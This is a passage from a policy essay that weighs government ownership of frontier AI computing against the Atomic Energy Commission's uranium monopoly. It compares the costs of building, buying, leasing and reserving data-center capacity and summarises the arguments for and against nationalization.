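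The government also doesn't control AI technology the way the AEC controlled enrichment technology, which allowed the AEC to replace its contractors. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing capacity, Epoch AI estimates, and most of the rest come from a few other firms, including Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centers. Two-thirds of the cost of an AI site is computing equipment, so a federal owner would pay most of its money to companies it could not replace.

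The Defense Production Act gives the government some leverage over suppliers, and Epoch AI notes that the government used it more than 100 times during the pandemic. Using it could get the government chips sooner, but private buyers would get that many fewer.

The fourth claim is the weakest. Epoch AI's estimate of a national project writes off existing chips over four years. Old chips still earn rent, which suggests that four years is too short for ordinary federal work, but it is reasonable for a government that needs to stay at the frontier.

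Federal buying is also slow. Oak Ridge has brought in a flagship supercomputer every four to six years (2012, 2018 and 2022), while chip designs now change every year or two. Argonne announced Solstice with Blackwell chips in October 2025. Nine months later, Los Alamos was planning machines around the next generation of chips, and Argonne was still looking for money. Lux went from announcement to the Top500 list in about a year, so a laboratory can move quickly when the machine is small and the supplier helps to pay.

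The government is far from being the main customer. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing went to research and half to serving around a billion users. In a separate analysis, it found that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the frontier developers. The federal government has committed a little more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). That is 0.6 percent of what the five hyperscalers are likely to spend this year, and it covers research projects as well as machines.

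Companies also supply part of the program's computing. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the program's projects had secured $2.5 billion of computing and technology from partners. The research teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and give the government the right to use them, whereas the AEC kept full ownership.

Military demand could grow fast, and outsiders can't see how much of it is classified. Congress could also make the government the only lawful customer, as it did in 1946. But enriched uranium had no private customers then, and closing AI to private customers would take a service away from more than a billion people. The five claims are most plausible together for a site sized for the government's own work, especially secret work, where the government would be the only customer and could accept chips a generation old.

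### Four routes, and what each would buy

The table compares four ways to get access to one gigawatt of servers, at Epoch AI's prices. The annual figure for building includes the purchase cost, spread over the life of the equipment.

| Route | Cost to the government | What it would control |
|---|---|---|
| Build a government-owned, contractor-operated site | $44 billion to build, or $8.5 billion a year in all | the site, the machines and who uses them |
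| Buy or seize an existing site | about $29 billion for one that is two years old, probably more | the same, once any tenants leave |
| Lease federal land to private builders | little, and it may collect rent | whatever the lease requires |
| Reserve capacity by contract | $8.5 billion to $14 billion a year | computing time until the contract ends |

Building its own facilities would give the government the most control but take the longest. It would have to compete with other buyers for power and turbines, or use its legal priority to go ahead of them. It could then close the site to outsiders, which matters most for weapons work and for experiments too dangerous to run elsewhere.

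Buying an existing site avoids most of the wait for power. The $29 billion figure is based on the assumption that the hardware loses half its value in two years while the buildings keep theirs. Sellers would probably ask for more while chips and power are scarce. Any existing customers would have to go elsewhere or become tenants of the government.

Seizing a site would not make it much cheaper, because the Constitution requires fair payment for property the government takes. The seizure would also need a legal basis. Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to head off a strike, three months after he approved the second enrichment expansion. In June the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize them without authority from Congress.

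It is doubtful that the Defense Production Act would let the government requisition power plants for an AI project, although Epoch AI suggests it would. Congress let the original 1950 act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The remaining law lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, but its reach is unsettled. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic provide its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that whether this was legal depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities "cut both ways".

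Taking over an AI developer would be a poor way for a government to get computers. If it bought all of OpenAI or Anthropic, it would get models, staff and many leases. The machines would still belong to the companies that lease them out, which are some of the most valuable in the world.

The government has so far bought small stakes. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* puts the total commitment at about $10 billion, most of it for a tenth of Intel. That would pay for less than a quarter of a one-gigawatt site. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, calculated in June 2026 that the Intel stake had grown in value to about $50 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, reported that OpenAI might also give the government shares, and President Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but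 worried about the legal issues.

None of these stakes would entitle the government to any computing time. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that lets it veto some of the company's decisions, shows that a veto can cost much less than ownership. But a veto can only block a company's actions, and the government would want a share of the machines' time.

The stakes also have a weaker legal basis than the AEC had. Congress created the AEC by statute and had a committee to oversee it. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told CBS News that the administration had built its portfolio without legislation. He expects the Democrats, who won control of Congress in the midterms, to investigate the portfolio next year.

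Leasing land costs the government almost nothing, but it gets little computing in return, as the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah show. It could ask for more when it negotiates a lease. If the Energy Department had reserved a tenth of the planned computing at Portsmouth, it would have about 800 megawatts, four times the reported load of Solstice. SB Energy would have wanted something in exchange, perhaps help with its loans or a smaller cleanup bill.

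Reserving capacity is closest to what the AEC did for electricity. The Pentagon has bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contract since 2022, so the practice is familiar. The lower figure in the table is what a supplier would need to charge to cover its costs. The higher one is based on the March 2026 rent for H100s, though a buyer as large as the government would expect a discount.

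Renting leaves the tenant with nothing at the end, which was a strong argument against renting a diffusion plant that would last fifty years. The argument is weaker for AI computing, because after five years an owner would have old chips, a building and a grid connection, and the connection might be worth the most.

### The case for a national project

The security argument came first. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work. He argued that no startup could handle AI far more capable than humans.

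The Atomic Energy Commission is the best precedent for government ownership of frontier compute. In 1946 Congress decided that the material for atomic bombs was too dangerous for private companies to own. If the most advanced models could do comparable harm, the same reasoning would apply to them, and large data centers are much easier to find and guard than software. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this didn't seem likely on the current path.

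The Genesis Mission is the closest the government has come to such a project. Its founding order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but it is a platform for government scientists and, as the Hamiltonian Journal points out, has no way to combine private companies' computing and engineering.

Another group of advocates cares more about who profits from AI and who controls it. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the big AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. His reasons, as People's Policy Project (2026) describes them, are that the companies trained their models on what everyone else had written, that voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and that the public would collect the dividends. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further, and says that executives who predict mass job losses from their own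 products can hardly call partial nationalization unfair.

The most practical version of public ownership is for the government to buy during a slump. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that it step in if investors lose faith in the two companies. They argue that both companies began with promises to serve the public and then gave way to market incentives, and that public ownership could align the models with democratic values. Buying in a slump would also answer the objection about cost, since data centers would be cheap too. But they would also be earning the least, so the government would have to want the computing itself rather than the income.

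### The case against

Adam Thierer opposes any government ownership or operation of frontier compute in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which designs and uses of AI will work. Competing firms find out by trying, while a government owner would have to choose which firms, technical approaches and applications to support. Thierer expects that companies would then put their effort into pleasing officials, and cites OECD studies of politically motivated interference in state-owned firms. Thierer would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general rules.

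DeHaven's objection is narrower and harder to answer. The government regulates AI companies and buys from them, so a financial stake in one of them would give it a conflict of interest. This would be less of a problem if the government only owned data centers and rented them out than if it owned shares in OpenAI, but it would still have to decide who got the chips in a shortage.

An essay in Lawfare argues that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model for AI because it had one use, a bomb, while AI has many. That narrow purpose also made uranium suited to a monopoly, because the AEC could measure its success in kilograms and had only one customer, which knew what it wanted.

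Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks nationalization usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and the allocation of computing, which the debate over seizing companies overlooks. By that definition, it has begun. As a middle course, Kalash proposes that developers that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy support give a public fund small, non-voting stakes. The public would share the profits, but the companies would still own the machines and decide how to use them.

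Union Carbide made gaseous diffusion much cheaper under the AEC's monopoly, which is evidence against the view that state ownership stops innovation. But the improvements were all to that one method, and the Paducah plant was still using it in 2013 as it lost customers to centrifuge plants. A government that owned frontier compute would have to decide whether to keep or replace its equipment with every new generation of chips.
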